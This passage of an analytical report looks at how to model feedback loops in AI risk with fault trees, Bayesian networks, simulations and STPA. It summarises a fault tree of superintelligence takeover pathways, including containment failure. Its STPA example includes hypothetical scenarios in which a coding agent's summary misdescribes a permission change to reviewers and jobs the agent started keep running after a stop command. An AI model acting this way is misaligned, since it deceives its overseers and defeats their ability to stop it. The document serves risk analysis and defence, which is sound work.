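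They make an exception for some loops that an analyst has to fix by hand. During a total power failure, a diesel generator needs battery power to start. A charger normally keeps the battery supplied, but it needs electricity that the generator isn't producing yet. The charger has definitely failed, so the analyst has to treat its failure as true instead of deleting it. A battery failure alone can then block this source of starting power.

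*How to Avoid the Generation of Circular Logic in a FTA* (Lim, Han and Yang, 2011) turns this exception into a general rule based on the system's initial state. If a generator is on standby, the analyst sets the returning failure to true, because the generator can't yet support the systems that are supposed to start it. If the generator is already running, the analyst sets the returning failure to false, because the generator can't have failed before something made it fail.

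The same final conditions can also have different results depending on what happened earlier, as *Analytic Methods to Calculate Fault Trees with Loops* (Porotsky, 2016) shows with a pair of equations almost identical to those for G and R. Suppose the company rents extra computers, which improves its models (g), and then uses the better models in research (m). When the lease ends, g becomes false, but G and R may continue to sustain each other. Another company might also end the year with m but without g or r, and never have started the loop. The equations would be the same for both companies, so an analyst would need their histories to tell which solution applied.

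Porotsky proves that this ambiguity disappears if basic events stay true once they become true and every gate can be expressed with AND and OR alone. If all the basic events also start out false, the system can reach only the smallest solution. He therefore replaces the returning event with "false", and criticises an aerospace handbook for advising analysts to cut loops without examining them.

If a loop keeps itself going, the analyst also needs to know what started it. Matsuoka (2024), in *Availability Analysis of a Loop Structured System*, analyses a household fuel cell that needs a battery to start the motor for its hydrogen pump. Once the cell produces electricity, it can run the motor without the battery. The equation for the cell contains an arbitrary term, which he sets to the battery's availability at the moment the cell started, so a later battery failure has no effect on the cell.

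The same idea works for the company. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the G–R loop was already running when the year began, independently of the other causes. The analyst can add this as a basic event, h, so that R = r OR (m AND (g OR h)). The probability of R is then 18.3%. This is better than choosing one of the extremes without saying so.

| Rule | What replaces the returning event | Probability of R in the example |
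|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Nothing; the analyst deletes it, except in loops that need fixing by hand | 9.75% |
| Lim and colleagues | True or false, depending on the initial state | 52.5% if the loop is already running, 9.75% if not |
| Porotsky | False, provided that his conditions hold | 9.75% |
| Matsuoka | Whatever started the loop | 18.3% with a 20% chance that it is already running |

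Specialists haven't fully settled whether methods for handling loops are exact. Matsuoka describes earlier recursive methods as approximate, whereas Yang and colleagues call their automatic method exact. They may disagree partly because they have different systems in mind, since Porotsky's conditions hold for a pump that stays broken but not for a fuel cell that starts and stops.

AI companies are often closer to the fuel cell. Models already do a substantial share of the research at some of them, and many starting causes, such as a funding round or a burst of competition, are temporary. The smallest solution is then a lower limit rather than a best estimate. An analyst can avoid some of the difficulty by defining G and R as departures from a plan that already includes the loop's usual effect, as the example does. But this works only if the company's plan did include that effect.

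### Balancing loops and NOT gates

A balancing loop causes a different problem because it needs a NOT gate, whose output is true when its input is false. Suppose competitive pressure (P) occurs if rivals are active (p) and there is no visible misuse (M) to make everyone slow down. Suppose pressure leads to misuse whenever security is poor (c). Then P = p AND NOT M, and M = P AND c. If rivals are active and security is poor, these equations reduce to P = NOT P, which has no solution.

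The contradiction arises because the tree allows only one answer about pressure for the whole year, even though pressure might rise in the spring, lead to misuse in the summer and fall in the autumn. The analyst could give each event a date, or leave out the restraining effect of misuse and state that the tree probably overestimates pressure. Leaving it out would also be sensible while it is uncertain whether misuse raises or lowers pressure (the sign of M→P).

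### Common causes in a tree

A common cause is easier to handle than a loop because its effects don't have to lead back to it. The main danger is that the analyst forgets it, and breaking loops doesn't correct that error. Suppose a plant has two generators and each fails to start 4.5% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail about 0.2% of the time. If a tenth of each generator's failures come from something that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, the figure triples to about 0.6%.

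Analysts can give a shared cause its own basic event and place it under every branch it affects. In Lim, Han and Yang's *Characteristics of a Circular Logic and Its Treatment*, the fault tree for a diesel generator has an entry for common-cause failure and a separate branch for support systems. The circular dependency runs through room cooling in the support branch, so an analyst can break the loop there without changing the common-cause entry.

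A solved loop looks like a set of common causes. In the solution for G and R, g and r each appear under both events, as they would if they were common causes and there were no loop. If the company banned extra automation outright, R could not happen and the probability of G would fall from 14.5% to 10%. But the solved equation for G is g OR r, which does not include R, so the ban appears to have no effect. The analyst should keep the original equations and solve them again for each proposed intervention.

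The solved events aren't independent either. G occurs whenever R does, so the probability of both is R's probability, 9.75%. Multiplying their separate probabilities would give only 1.4%.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applies fault trees to a process that is largely a feedback loop. It focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI creates a more intelligent AI, which creates a still more intelligent one. This could end in an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. The paper's model, ASI-PATH, combines a fault tree with an influence diagram, whose arrows show how interventions such as research review boards could affect events in the tree.

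The top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. It requires that the superintelligence gain a decisive advantage over humanity AND that it act unsafely. Each of these requires three further conditions:

| For a decisive advantage | For unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail |
| People create a "seed AI" that can start the process | The AI doesn't make its own goals safe |
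| Containment fails | Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely |

All six conditions must hold, so preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe in the model. This is useful even without probabilities, which Barrett and Baum don't assign. If each condition had a 50% chance and all were independent, the probability of catastrophe would be about 1.6%. If the three conditions for unsafe actions always occurred together, the probability would rise to 6.25%. A race between developers might connect several conditions this way, since haste could weaken both containment and work on safe goals.

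Self-improvement appears mainly under "Containment fails", as a failure of limits on "takeoff", the period in which the AI improves itself. A hard takeoff is too fast for people to intervene, while a soft one leaves them time. Either could happen through more hardware, better hardware or better software, which makes six basic events. The tree reduces the loop to whether each of these events happens. It roughly distinguishes fast takeoffs from slow ones, but it does not represent the number of rounds of self-improvement, the size of each improvement or the possibility that each new AI is harder to contain than the last.

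This may be enough for an analyst who wants to know what would have to go wrong. It is less useful to a company partway through the process, because the tree treats "Seed AI is created" as a yes-or-no event, whereas Anthropic has been automating its research gradually. The tree also contains no dates, although an earlier date would raise the risk on one branch and lower it on another. Barrett and Baum note that creating a seed AI earlier might make takeoff slower and easier to contain, but would leave less time to design it safely.

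Barrett and Baum label some of their gates "AND/OR?" because nobody knows which is right. One connects four safety measures that developers might build into a seed AI, such as goals that stay stable as it improves. If any one measure is enough to keep the AI safe, all four must fail before it is unsafe, so the gate is an AND. If the AI needs all four, a single failure makes it unsafe, so the gate is an OR. If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that the AI is unsafe is about 6% with the AND gate and about 94% with the OR gate. More precise estimates for the individual measures would do little to settle which gate is right. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version of the gate, which at least makes the disagreement visible.

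### Pathways traced in both directions

Probabilistic risk assessment is the wider practice of estimating how likely and how severe accidents are, often with fault trees and event trees. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to extend the nuclear tradition of this practice to general-purpose AI. They argue that it needs substantial changes, because an AI system can fail in new ways that the analyst didn't draw. They compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

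In their framework, assessors start from "aspects" of an AI system, such as its capabilities and what it knows about a subject, and trace pathways from these to harm in society. They estimate likelihood and severity, record their evidence and assumptions, and put the results in a report card. Jackson and colleagues say that assessors trace the pathways both forward from the system and backward from the harm, and call the approach "robust and defensible". Wisakanto is an author of both papers, so this endorsement isn't independent.

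Tracing both forward from the system and backward from the harm can reveal links that a single pass would miss. An assessor who starts from a model's coding ability might think of cyberattacks but overlook the criminals' need for stolen passwords. Another who starts from an attack on a hospital would probably ask how the attackers got in. But both assessors are looking for the same one-way chain from the system to the harm.

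A return path would need a link from the harm, or from an event along the way, back to an aspect of the system. For example, a cyberattack might lead customers to demand better automated defences, and the developer might then train a model with stronger cyber skills. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that AI can produce complex feedback loops in society, but tracing a pathway backward doesn't create such a link. A reviewer can check an assessment for a return path by looking for a pathway whose last step changes the system it started from. A pathway that only shows harm growing as it spreads represents amplification without a return.

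The framework estimates probabilities in bands, such as orders of magnitude, because precise figures would be hard to defend. Bands also reduce the effect of some mistakes about loops. If one band ran from 1% to 10%, it would contain both the 5% and 9.75% estimates for R, so deleting the link from G to R would not change the report card. The 52.5% estimate would fall into the next band up. For a loop like this one, assessors would do better to find out whether it is already running than to refine the probabilities of its starting causes.

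### Why analysts still use trees

Trees have advantages over diagrams that can contain a loop. The G–R tree shows the company a minimal cut set, {g, m}, that is easy to overlook in a matrix of weights. The company may be unable to predict a breakthrough in training, but it can decide how quickly to use the results in its own research. A causal loop diagram would show an arrow from G to R but wouldn't make clear that the arrow depends on this decision.

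Barrett and Baum argue that even a tree without numbers can help people communicate about a risk, find the main uncertainties and choose early events to monitor. They think established methods remain useful even though superintelligence is novel in some respects, because the analysis still concerns events and conditions that arise as people interact with technology they have built. This argument is more convincing for the conditions that must hold before a takeoff than for the takeoff itself.

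An auditor can also check a tree one gate at a time. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, they restate this as requiring both a takeoff *and* a failure to contain the superintelligence. If each event independently has a 50% chance, the probability that containment fails is 75% under the first version and 25% under the second. The second makes more sense, since a superintelligence that stays contained has no decisive advantage. A reader can find this mistake without special knowledge of AI, but finding a similar one in a long narrative or a simulation with hundreds of parameters would be much harder.

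Auditors can do this only for what the tree includes, and they may have trouble comparing its results with those of other models. Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on which structure, such as a fault tree, event tree or Bayesian network, suits a given kind of AI risk, and that results from different structures are hard to compare. If one team's fault tree gives a 9.75% chance of R and another team's simulation gives 18%, the company should first check what each team assumed about the loop at the start of the year.

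## Putting numbers on a loop

A network of probabilities can follow the loop between capability gain (G) and automated research (R) from one period to the next, which a fault tree cannot do. A simulation can follow amounts, such as the number of unreviewed code changes. Both methods need a number for every link, even those with little evidence.

### Why a Bayesian network can't contain a loop

In a Bayesian network, each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. To find the probability of a complete outcome, such as G and R both happening, the analyst multiplies the matching entries from each table. If the arrows from causes to effects never form a loop, the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%.

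With a loop, they usually don't. Suppose the invented company's experts fill in these two tables.

| | If the other event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of R, given G | 60% | 20% |
| Probability of G, given R | 50% | 10% |

Multiplying the entries gives 30% for both events, 4% for G alone, 10% for R alone and 72% for neither, which add up to 116%. Dividing each by 1.16 brings the total to 100%, but R would then happen in 88% of the cases where G does, instead of the 60% the experts gave.

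*On the Foundations of Cycles in Bayesian Networks* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2023) shows that a pair of tables like this may fit no set of joint probabilities, exactly one, or infinitely many. None fits here, because the experts say that G multiplies the odds of R by six and R multiplies the odds of G by nine, and those two ratios must be equal in any single set of joint probabilities. Infinitely many sets fit if each event happens exactly when the other does, since any probability that both happen is then consistent with the tables. The same ambiguity allowed G and R to support each other in the fault tree.

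Both tables can still come from sound research. In an example from Baier and colleagues, one study reports how many people with fever have Covid-19, and another reports how many people with Covid-19 have a fever. An analyst who combines the two in one network creates a loop between fever and Covid-19.

### Copying the variables for each period

The usual solution is a dynamic Bayesian network, which has a separate copy of each variable for each period. *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) formally defines one with some arrows that stay within a period and others that lead to the next. Only the arrows within a period have to be acyclic. *Deriving a Stationary Dynamic Bayesian Network from a Logic Program* gives a mechanical rule for choosing between the two kinds. If a new arrow would close a loop, it starts from the previous period's copy of the variable instead.

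The rule works best if the slow arrow crosses into the next period. In the invented company, better models take weeks to change how people work (G→R), while faster research takes months to produce a better model (R→G). With half-year periods, the loop becomes the chain G₁ → R₁ → G₂ → R₂, and the experts' numbers now fit.

| Variable | Direct cause | Probability if the cause happened | Probability if it didn't |
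|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | None | 10% in all cases | 10% in all cases |
| R₁ | G₁ | 60% | 20% |
| G₂ | R₁ | 50% | 10% |
| R₂ | G₂ | 60% | 20% |

The probability of R₁ is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 24%. The same method gives 19.6% for G₂ and 27.8% for R₂. If the company learns that G₁ has happened, the probability of G₂ rises to 34%. If it then forbids extra automation for the rest of the first half-year, that probability falls to 10%. The solved fault tree did not show this effect because R had dropped out of the equation for G.

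Over many more periods, the probability of G settles at about 21% and that of R at about 29%. The loop is fairly weak, since each event raises the probability of the other by 40 percentage points and a full round therefore passes on 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of any change. This fraction is the loop gain in a different form. Baier and colleagues prove that a network with loops always has a long-run answer of this kind if the analyst averages over time, but the answer can depend on where the analyst cuts the loop. In this example, the chance that both events happen in the same period settles at 12.9% if G comes first in each period and 14.3% if R does. Baier and colleagues also warn that inventing an order of events when nobody knows which came first can produce spurious results.

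### What the copies cost

With only the arrow from G to R, the company needs three probabilities. The two-period version needs five if the table for R stays the same, or seven if it changes. Over six years of half-year periods, the count stays at five if the tables are fixed but rises to 47 if they change every period. Fixed tables keep the count low by assuming that a new model in the sixth year will change the company's research exactly as much as one does today.

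The number of probabilities required rises faster when hazards have several causes. In the six-hazard example with all ten links, the tables that carry the hazards from one period to the next need 20 probabilities. They need 40 if each hazard also depends on its own state in the previous period, as a breach or a staff shortage surely does. If each hazard can also be low, medium or high instead of present or absent, they need 252. The company would struggle to support ten of these probabilities with data.

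A dynamic network also uses the same time step for every process, which *Gene regulatory network inference* (2018), a survey of methods for working out how genes affect each other, calls a potentially serious limit. In the invented company, replacing a reviewer takes six months, so a network with weekly steps would need about 26 copies of every variable to cover it. Half-year steps would miss a reassignment that takes an afternoon. The survey suggests continuous-time models as an alternative.

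### A network for deciding when risk is too high

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds. They criticise AI companies' current cyber thresholds for using yes-or-no cut-offs and undefined words such as "meaningful". Their sample threshold concerns models that change attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope. They divide it into variables that someone could estimate, and work through the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money.

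The variables include how realistic the messages are, how well attackers choose their targets, how much of the work they automate and how many attacks they launch. The evidence cited for targeting is an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in automated, personalised messages, about the same as for messages written by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. The evidence cited for volume is industry counts, which rose from about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. The experiment is direct evidence of what AI can do, but the rise in volume is weaker evidence of AI's contribution because it began before criminals had good language models.

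The method can combine expert opinion with data. It treats an expert's estimate as a number of imaginary observations, using more of them when the expert is more confident. For example, if an estimate of 20% counts as ten observations, two of them bad, and eight of the next 20 real cases turn out badly, the new estimate is (2 + 8)/(10 + 20), or about 33%.

Phishing also shows where such a network would need a loop. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the quality of phishing detection affects the volume of attacks. But a wave of attacks also leads companies to buy better filters, and an arrow for that effect would close a loop. They acknowledge this limit of the threshold network in their workshop paper. Regular updates don't fix this, because new evidence changes the numbers in the tables without adding a missing arrow. The threshold paper does recommend reviewing the structure as well as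 the numbers.

### Dependence without direction

Sometimes an analyst knows that two hazards tend to occur together but not why. A copula is a function that joins the separate probabilities of several hazards into a joint probability. Touzet and colleagues recommend copulas for modelling dependence without assuming that one hazard causes the other, and Bayesian networks for causal relationships. They warn that choosing the right copula can be hard.

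That choice matters most for bad outcomes. Suppose weakened oversight and a security breach each have a 10% chance of occurring this year, perhaps partly because of the same hiring freeze. The last three rows below have the same overall correlation (a Kendall rank correlation of one third) but different copulas.

| Assumption about how the hazards are linked | Chance that both occur |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0% |
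| Linked mainly in good years (Clayton copula) | 1.8% |
| Linked evenly in good and bad years (Gaussian copula) | 3.2% |
| Linked mainly in bad years (reversed Clayton copula) | 5.3% |

The last figure is 1/(1/*u* + 1/*v* − 1), where *u* and *v* are the two separate probabilities. The company would need records of many bad years to tell which row applies, and it has none. Even the right copula couldn't predict what would happen if the company improved its oversight, because a copula doesn't specify what causes what. A copula is a reasonable way to allow for an unidentified common cause, but it can't represent a feedback loop.

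Touzet and colleagues also mention Markov chains, in which each step depends on the outcome of the one before. They give the example of a criminal's phishing attempts, which a simple model might treat as independent even though criminals learn from their failures. If each of 100 attempts has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 9.5%. If each failure raises the next attempt's chance by about 2% in relative terms, the chance of at least one success is about 27%.

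### Doubts about adding complexity

Most current models of AI risk assume independence, which can follow from another assumption. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which estimates yearly losses from AI-assisted attacks, assumes that every step of an attack is necessary for it to succeed, and derives a form of independence between steps from this. The paper presents its networks as a starting point for relaxing such assumptions. According to the workshop paper, one reason to relax them is that an AI model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

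Most current models also describe one likely attack on a defender who doesn't react, although a real attack can involve hours or weeks of moves and countermoves. Jackson and colleagues consider it technically feasible to add dated variables, rules for how defenders respond, or explicit feedback. But each addition brings more possible correlations to estimate, which may add so much uncertainty that it defeats the purpose. Many participants doubted that the available data justified more complex models, which could give a false sense of accuracy.

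They discussed less demanding alternatives. One was to keep a model static and replace it often, though they worried that the field lacks the resources to keep up. Another was to build several simple models with different assumptions and check whether the possible interventions rank in the same order in each. A company choosing between two safeguards may not need to know the total risk if the same safeguard ranks higher in every plausible model.

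### A brake that comes too late

Stock-and-flow simulations work better when timing matters more than probability. A stock is an amount that builds up, such as the number of unreviewed changes, and a flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves it. Causal loop diagrams draw both the same way, which makes it easy to assume that slowing a flow will shrink the stock.

Suppose reviewers at the invented company can handle 100 code changes a week and its models write 100. The number written grows by 5% a week, while the number of reviewers stays the same. The company merges the changes that reviewers don't reach and lists them for later review. Eventually management notices the list and pauses the machine-written changes. This is a balancing loop, because more unreviewed changes lead to a pause, which reduces their number, but it works only after a delay.

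These numbers are invented. In the first week of growth, the models write 105 changes and five go unreviewed. In the second week, they write about 110 and ten more go unreviewed. After *n* weeks, the number of unreviewed changes on the list is the sum of 100 × (1.05ᵏ − 1) for every week *k* from 1 to *n*.

| Delay before the pause | Unreviewed changes | Changes written in the last week | Time to clear the list if machine-written changes stop |
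|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 53 | 122 | Half a week |
| 8 weeks | 203 | 148 | 2 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 471 | 180 | Nearly 5 weeks |

Tripling the delay from 4 weeks to 12 multiplies the list about ninefold. Most of this increase would occur even without compound growth. If the shortfall rose by five each week (5, 10, 15 and so on), the list would contain 50 changes after 4 weeks and 390 after 12, almost eight times as many. The list grows roughly with the square of the delay because a longer delay adds more weeks of shortfall, and the shortfall is larger in later weeks.

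The company could therefore go far past its own limit. If managers decide to pause once the list passes 50, they will make that decision in week 4. If they then need eight weeks to agree on the details and reassign the work, the list will have reached 471.

The effect of a pause also depends on what the company pauses. If it only stops output from growing after 12 weeks, its models will keep writing 180 changes a week and the list will keep growing by 80 a week. Cutting output to 100 a week would keep the list at the same length. To shorten it, the company would have to cut output below 100 or add reviewers.

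A simulation like this can compare safeguards. With a 12-week delay, halving the growth rate to 2.5% a week would reduce the list from 471 changes to 214. Shortening the delay to 8 weeks instead would reduce it to 203, and might be easier, for example if managers agreed in advance who could order a pause.

The model leaves out any harm the unreviewed changes do. Suppose every ten of them create enough repair work to reduce the reviewers' output by one review a week. This adds a reinforcing loop, because a longer list leaves less time for reviewing. The list then reaches 58 after 4 weeks, 10% more than before, and 681 after 12 weeks, 44% more than before. The first increase is smaller because a fast brake gives the reinforcing loop little time to work. The two versions give different list sizes, but in both of them shortening the delay to 8 weeks helps slightly more than halving the growth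 rate. The workshop participants were looking for this kind of agreement between simple models.

A company can count most of these inputs, unlike the probability that someone will steal a model. Its records would show how many changes its models write, how many of those changes people review, and how long the last pause took to arrange.

### AI research that improves AI

The loop between capability gain and automated research is harder to measure, but economists have begun to try. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself. They separate stocks from flows for the same reason as above. The main stock in their model is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train an AI system of a given ability. The flow is the rate at which researchers improve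 that efficiency.

An acceleration is self-sustaining if the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises as efficiency rises, even though the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Each link in a feedback loop has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the effect for a 1% change in the cause. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength, and adding the strengths of all the loops gives a total. The acceleration is self-sustaining if this total is above 1. If the total were 1.5, a fourfold rise in efficiency would double the growth rate. If it were 0.5, the same rise would halve the growth rate. If it were exactly 1, the growth rate would stay constant.

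This differs from the loop gain calculated from a design structure matrix, although the threshold is also 1. With a total below 1, AI can still improve quickly after the first few rounds as long as companies keep adding people and computers, but the loop can't make up the difference if companies stop adding them.

Two loops contribute to the total in their baseline model. Earlier improvements can make new ones easier or harder to find, which has an elasticity *a*. Improvements also raise AI capability, which adds to research effort, which produces more improvements. If these three links have elasticities *b*, *c* and *d*, the condition is *a* + *bcd* > 1. When *a* is below 1, this is the same as

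*d*/(1 − *a*) × *c* × *b* > 1

| Term | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *d*/(1 − *a*) | Return to research: how much efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort | About 1 |
| *c* | How much research effort rises with AI capability | Unknown |
| *b* | How much AI capability rises with efficiency | About 6.5 |

The return to research is about 1 because Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and research effort to triple each year. The 6.5 comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. They estimate that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The condition therefore holds if one more point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15%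 more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on that number, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point. Meeting the condition would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

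The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when later stages of training are included. If research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%, so the condition would hold. But the 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and faster engineers speed up only part of the research. With a twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the figure would be about 4% per point, and the condition would fail under either estimate of efficiency.

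An average can also hide a recent change. If output rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first eight points and to 4 times its original level by the sixteenth, growth would still average 9% per point overall, but it would average about 13% per point over the last eight.

The feedback may already be stronger than this, because the estimate leaves out a loop in which better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more computers to train better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of the model, where it increases the total, and they consider it obvious that AI companies already benefit from it. They leave it out of the calculation partly because it needs five more elasticities and partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Recent evidence on AI's role in research also suggests stronger feedback. Anthropic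 reported that in April 2026 its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers in 64% of comparisons of research decisions, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The hundredfold rise suggests that OpenAI finds its models much more useful, but it also means that research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes. Unless efficiency gains have sped up to match, the return to research is lower than 1. The omitted economic loop is a better objection, because 15% may be too strict a test for an AI company that can turn better models into more computing power.

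There are also reasons to expect the feedback to weaken. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms are useless without enough computing power, so a company with a fixed number of computers would eventually stop improving, however good its AI researchers were. Automation may also cause only a temporary speedup. Much as in Amdahl's law, if AI can make only one of two necessary training steps cheaper, the other step limits the total saving until AI can improve that step too.

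Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones that matter for most economic work. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so an AI company could see its models improve very quickly at AI research and much more slowly at, say, planning a complicated fraud. It might be better for the invented company to split capability gain into two hazards, since G→R and G→M may depend on different abilities.

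### When a diagram is the better choice

A causal loop diagram with signs and delays but no other numbers is often enough. It is better when people disagree about the sign of a link, as they do about whether misuse eases or increases competitive pressure (M→P). Giving that link a precise strength would hide the disagreement. Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight even when their accuracy is doubtful.

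A diagram is also better when the plausible range for a loop includes both harmless and runaway growth. With the figures above, the product for the loop between G and R could be about 0.3 or about 1.2, depending on which published estimates the company chose. Reporting the midpoint would be misleading. The company would do better to state that the loop may be close to self-sustaining and to measure how much research speeds up with each new model.

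Numbers are worth the effort when the decision depends on an amount or a date and the company can measure the inputs. They help in deciding how quickly managers must be able to order a pause, for example, because a diagram shows a delay as the same two short strokes across an arrow whether it lasts 4 weeks or 12. Someone also has to keep the model up to date, and a wrong arrow in last year's diagram is easier to notice and correct than a wrong table in a network with 252 probabilities.

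The company can start with the diagram in either case. Jackson and colleagues, like Barrett and Baum, think building a risk model is useful even before it contains any numbers. The heads of model review and customer safety aren't ready to estimate an arrow's strength until they agree on which way it points.

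## Analysing who controls what with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) focuses on who could step in when a hazard develops and how they would know that they should. A causal loop diagram can show that automated research weakens oversight without showing either of these. In STPA, the analyst works out who gives commands to whom, what information comes back, and how each command could contribute to harm. This doesn't require numbers, so a company can do it before it can estimate the strength of any link in the diagram.

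Leveson developed STPA with John Thomas, also of MIT. Their *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a property of the whole system that depends on how its parts interact. For example, if every airline chose its own times and routes, too many planes might try to land in Chicago at 5 pm, even though no airline had failed or made an error. Air traffic control prevents this by imposing limits on all the airlines.

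Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) applies the same idea to organisations. Managers constrain engineers, regulators constrain companies, and each level relies on reports from the level below. On this view, an accident means that some controller failed to keep the system within safe limits, and the analyst looks for ways that could happen.

### Following one command through the four steps

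Suppose engineers at the invented company give coding tasks to AI agents, which work on each task for up to three hours without supervision. An oversight team watches for trouble and can send one command, "stop this run".

In the first step, the analyst names the losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable. The company chooses two: thieves obtain one of its models, or a flawed product harms its customers. Next come the hazards, the system states that could lead to those losses in bad conditions. Two are enough here:

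- H1: An agent is changing the company's systems in ways that nobody authorised.
- H2: More agents are running than the oversight team can watch.

The analyst also draws a boundary around what the company can control, which leaves rivals and thieves outside it. Weakened oversight (O), which was a single row in the risk register, is split up here. H2 covers part of it, and the rest will appear among the reasons the stop command goes wrong.

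The second step is to draw a diagram of the control structure. Controllers with more authority usually go higher up. Arrows for commands point down, and arrows for information point up. A table can show the same content.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Information it gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Engineers and the oversight team | Deadlines; a limit on how many agents may run | Weekly report on progress and stopped runs |
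| Engineers | The agents | Tasks; access permissions | Finished code; test results |
| Oversight team | The agents | "Stop this run" | Automated alerts; each agent's summary of its work |
| Agents | Code and computers | Edits; new jobs | Error messages; test results |

Each controller also has a process model, which is its beliefs about what it controls, and a way of choosing commands based on those beliefs. For example, an oversight team that believes a run is harmless won't stop it, however good its rules for stopping runs are.

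The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four ways, which the next table applies to the command "stop this run".

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not providing the command causes a hazard | The team lets a run continue while the agent changes access permissions that have nothing to do with its task |
| Providing it causes a hazard | The team stops an agent halfway through repairing the login system, which leaves the system open |
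| Too early, too late or out of order | The team stops the run after the agent has given an outside program access to the code |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The team lets the agent resume before anyone has checked what it changed |

The second row doesn't fit H1 or H2, so the analyst should go back and add a third hazard, that outsiders can enter the company's systems. Going back like this is normal, and *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which adapts STPA to AI, describes the steps as iterative. It also gives a full unsafe control action five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. The first row would become "the oversight team does not send 'stop this run' while an agent is changing permissions outside its task (H1)". Without the context, the entry would be useless, because most of the time the team is right not to stop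 anything.

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would act unsafely or why a good command would have no effect. Beginners often get stuck here. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to help them and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. For the stop command, the scenarios might include these:

- Missing information: the alerts cover the main code store but not the computers for experiments, so the team never hears about the run.
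- False information: the agent's summary describes the change as "tidying up permissions", and the reviewer believes it.
- Late information: the agents set off 30 alerts an hour and the team can check 20. After six hours, 60 alerts are waiting and a new one will wait three hours, by which time the run has ended.
- A correct belief but no command: the reviewer recognises the problem, but an important release depends on the run and she isn't sure she has the authority to stop it.
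- A command without effect: the agent's main program ends, but two jobs that it started carry on, while the reviewer's screen shows "stopped".

An analyst who looked only for failures and errors could easily miss the third scenario, because everyone in it follows the procedure and works at full speed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applied STPA and two other methods to an AI company's coding agent, also found that delays can make valid commands ineffective.

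Each scenario should lead to a requirement. The company could make the stop command end every job a run has started, and pause a run automatically if its alert has waited more than ten minutes.

### Two meanings of feedback

In STPA, feedback is information that returns to a controller, such as an alert or the agent's summary. In a feedback loop among hazards, each hazard changes how likely or severe another is, whether or not anyone receives information. In the company's original register, for example, misuse cases took reviewers away from their work, and the flaws they then missed led to more misuse.

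Leveson and Thomas describe two cases that involve feedback only in the STPA sense of information reaching a controller, not in the sense of two hazards making each other worse. The ground sensors on the Mars Polar Lander's legs gave a false signal as the legs unfolded, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres up. In a flight simulator at an Austrian university, the brake pedals kept breaking because the software didn't show the slight dip of the nose when a plane comes to a stop. Without that cue, pilots pressed longer and harder than they would in a real plane.

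STPA control diagrams and causal loop diagrams are easy to confuse because both contain loops of arrows. An arrow in a control diagram stands for a command or a report, while an arrow in a causal loop diagram means that a rise in one quantity raises or lowers another. Loops in an STPA diagram therefore don't necessarily mean that the analyst has looked for loops among the hazards.

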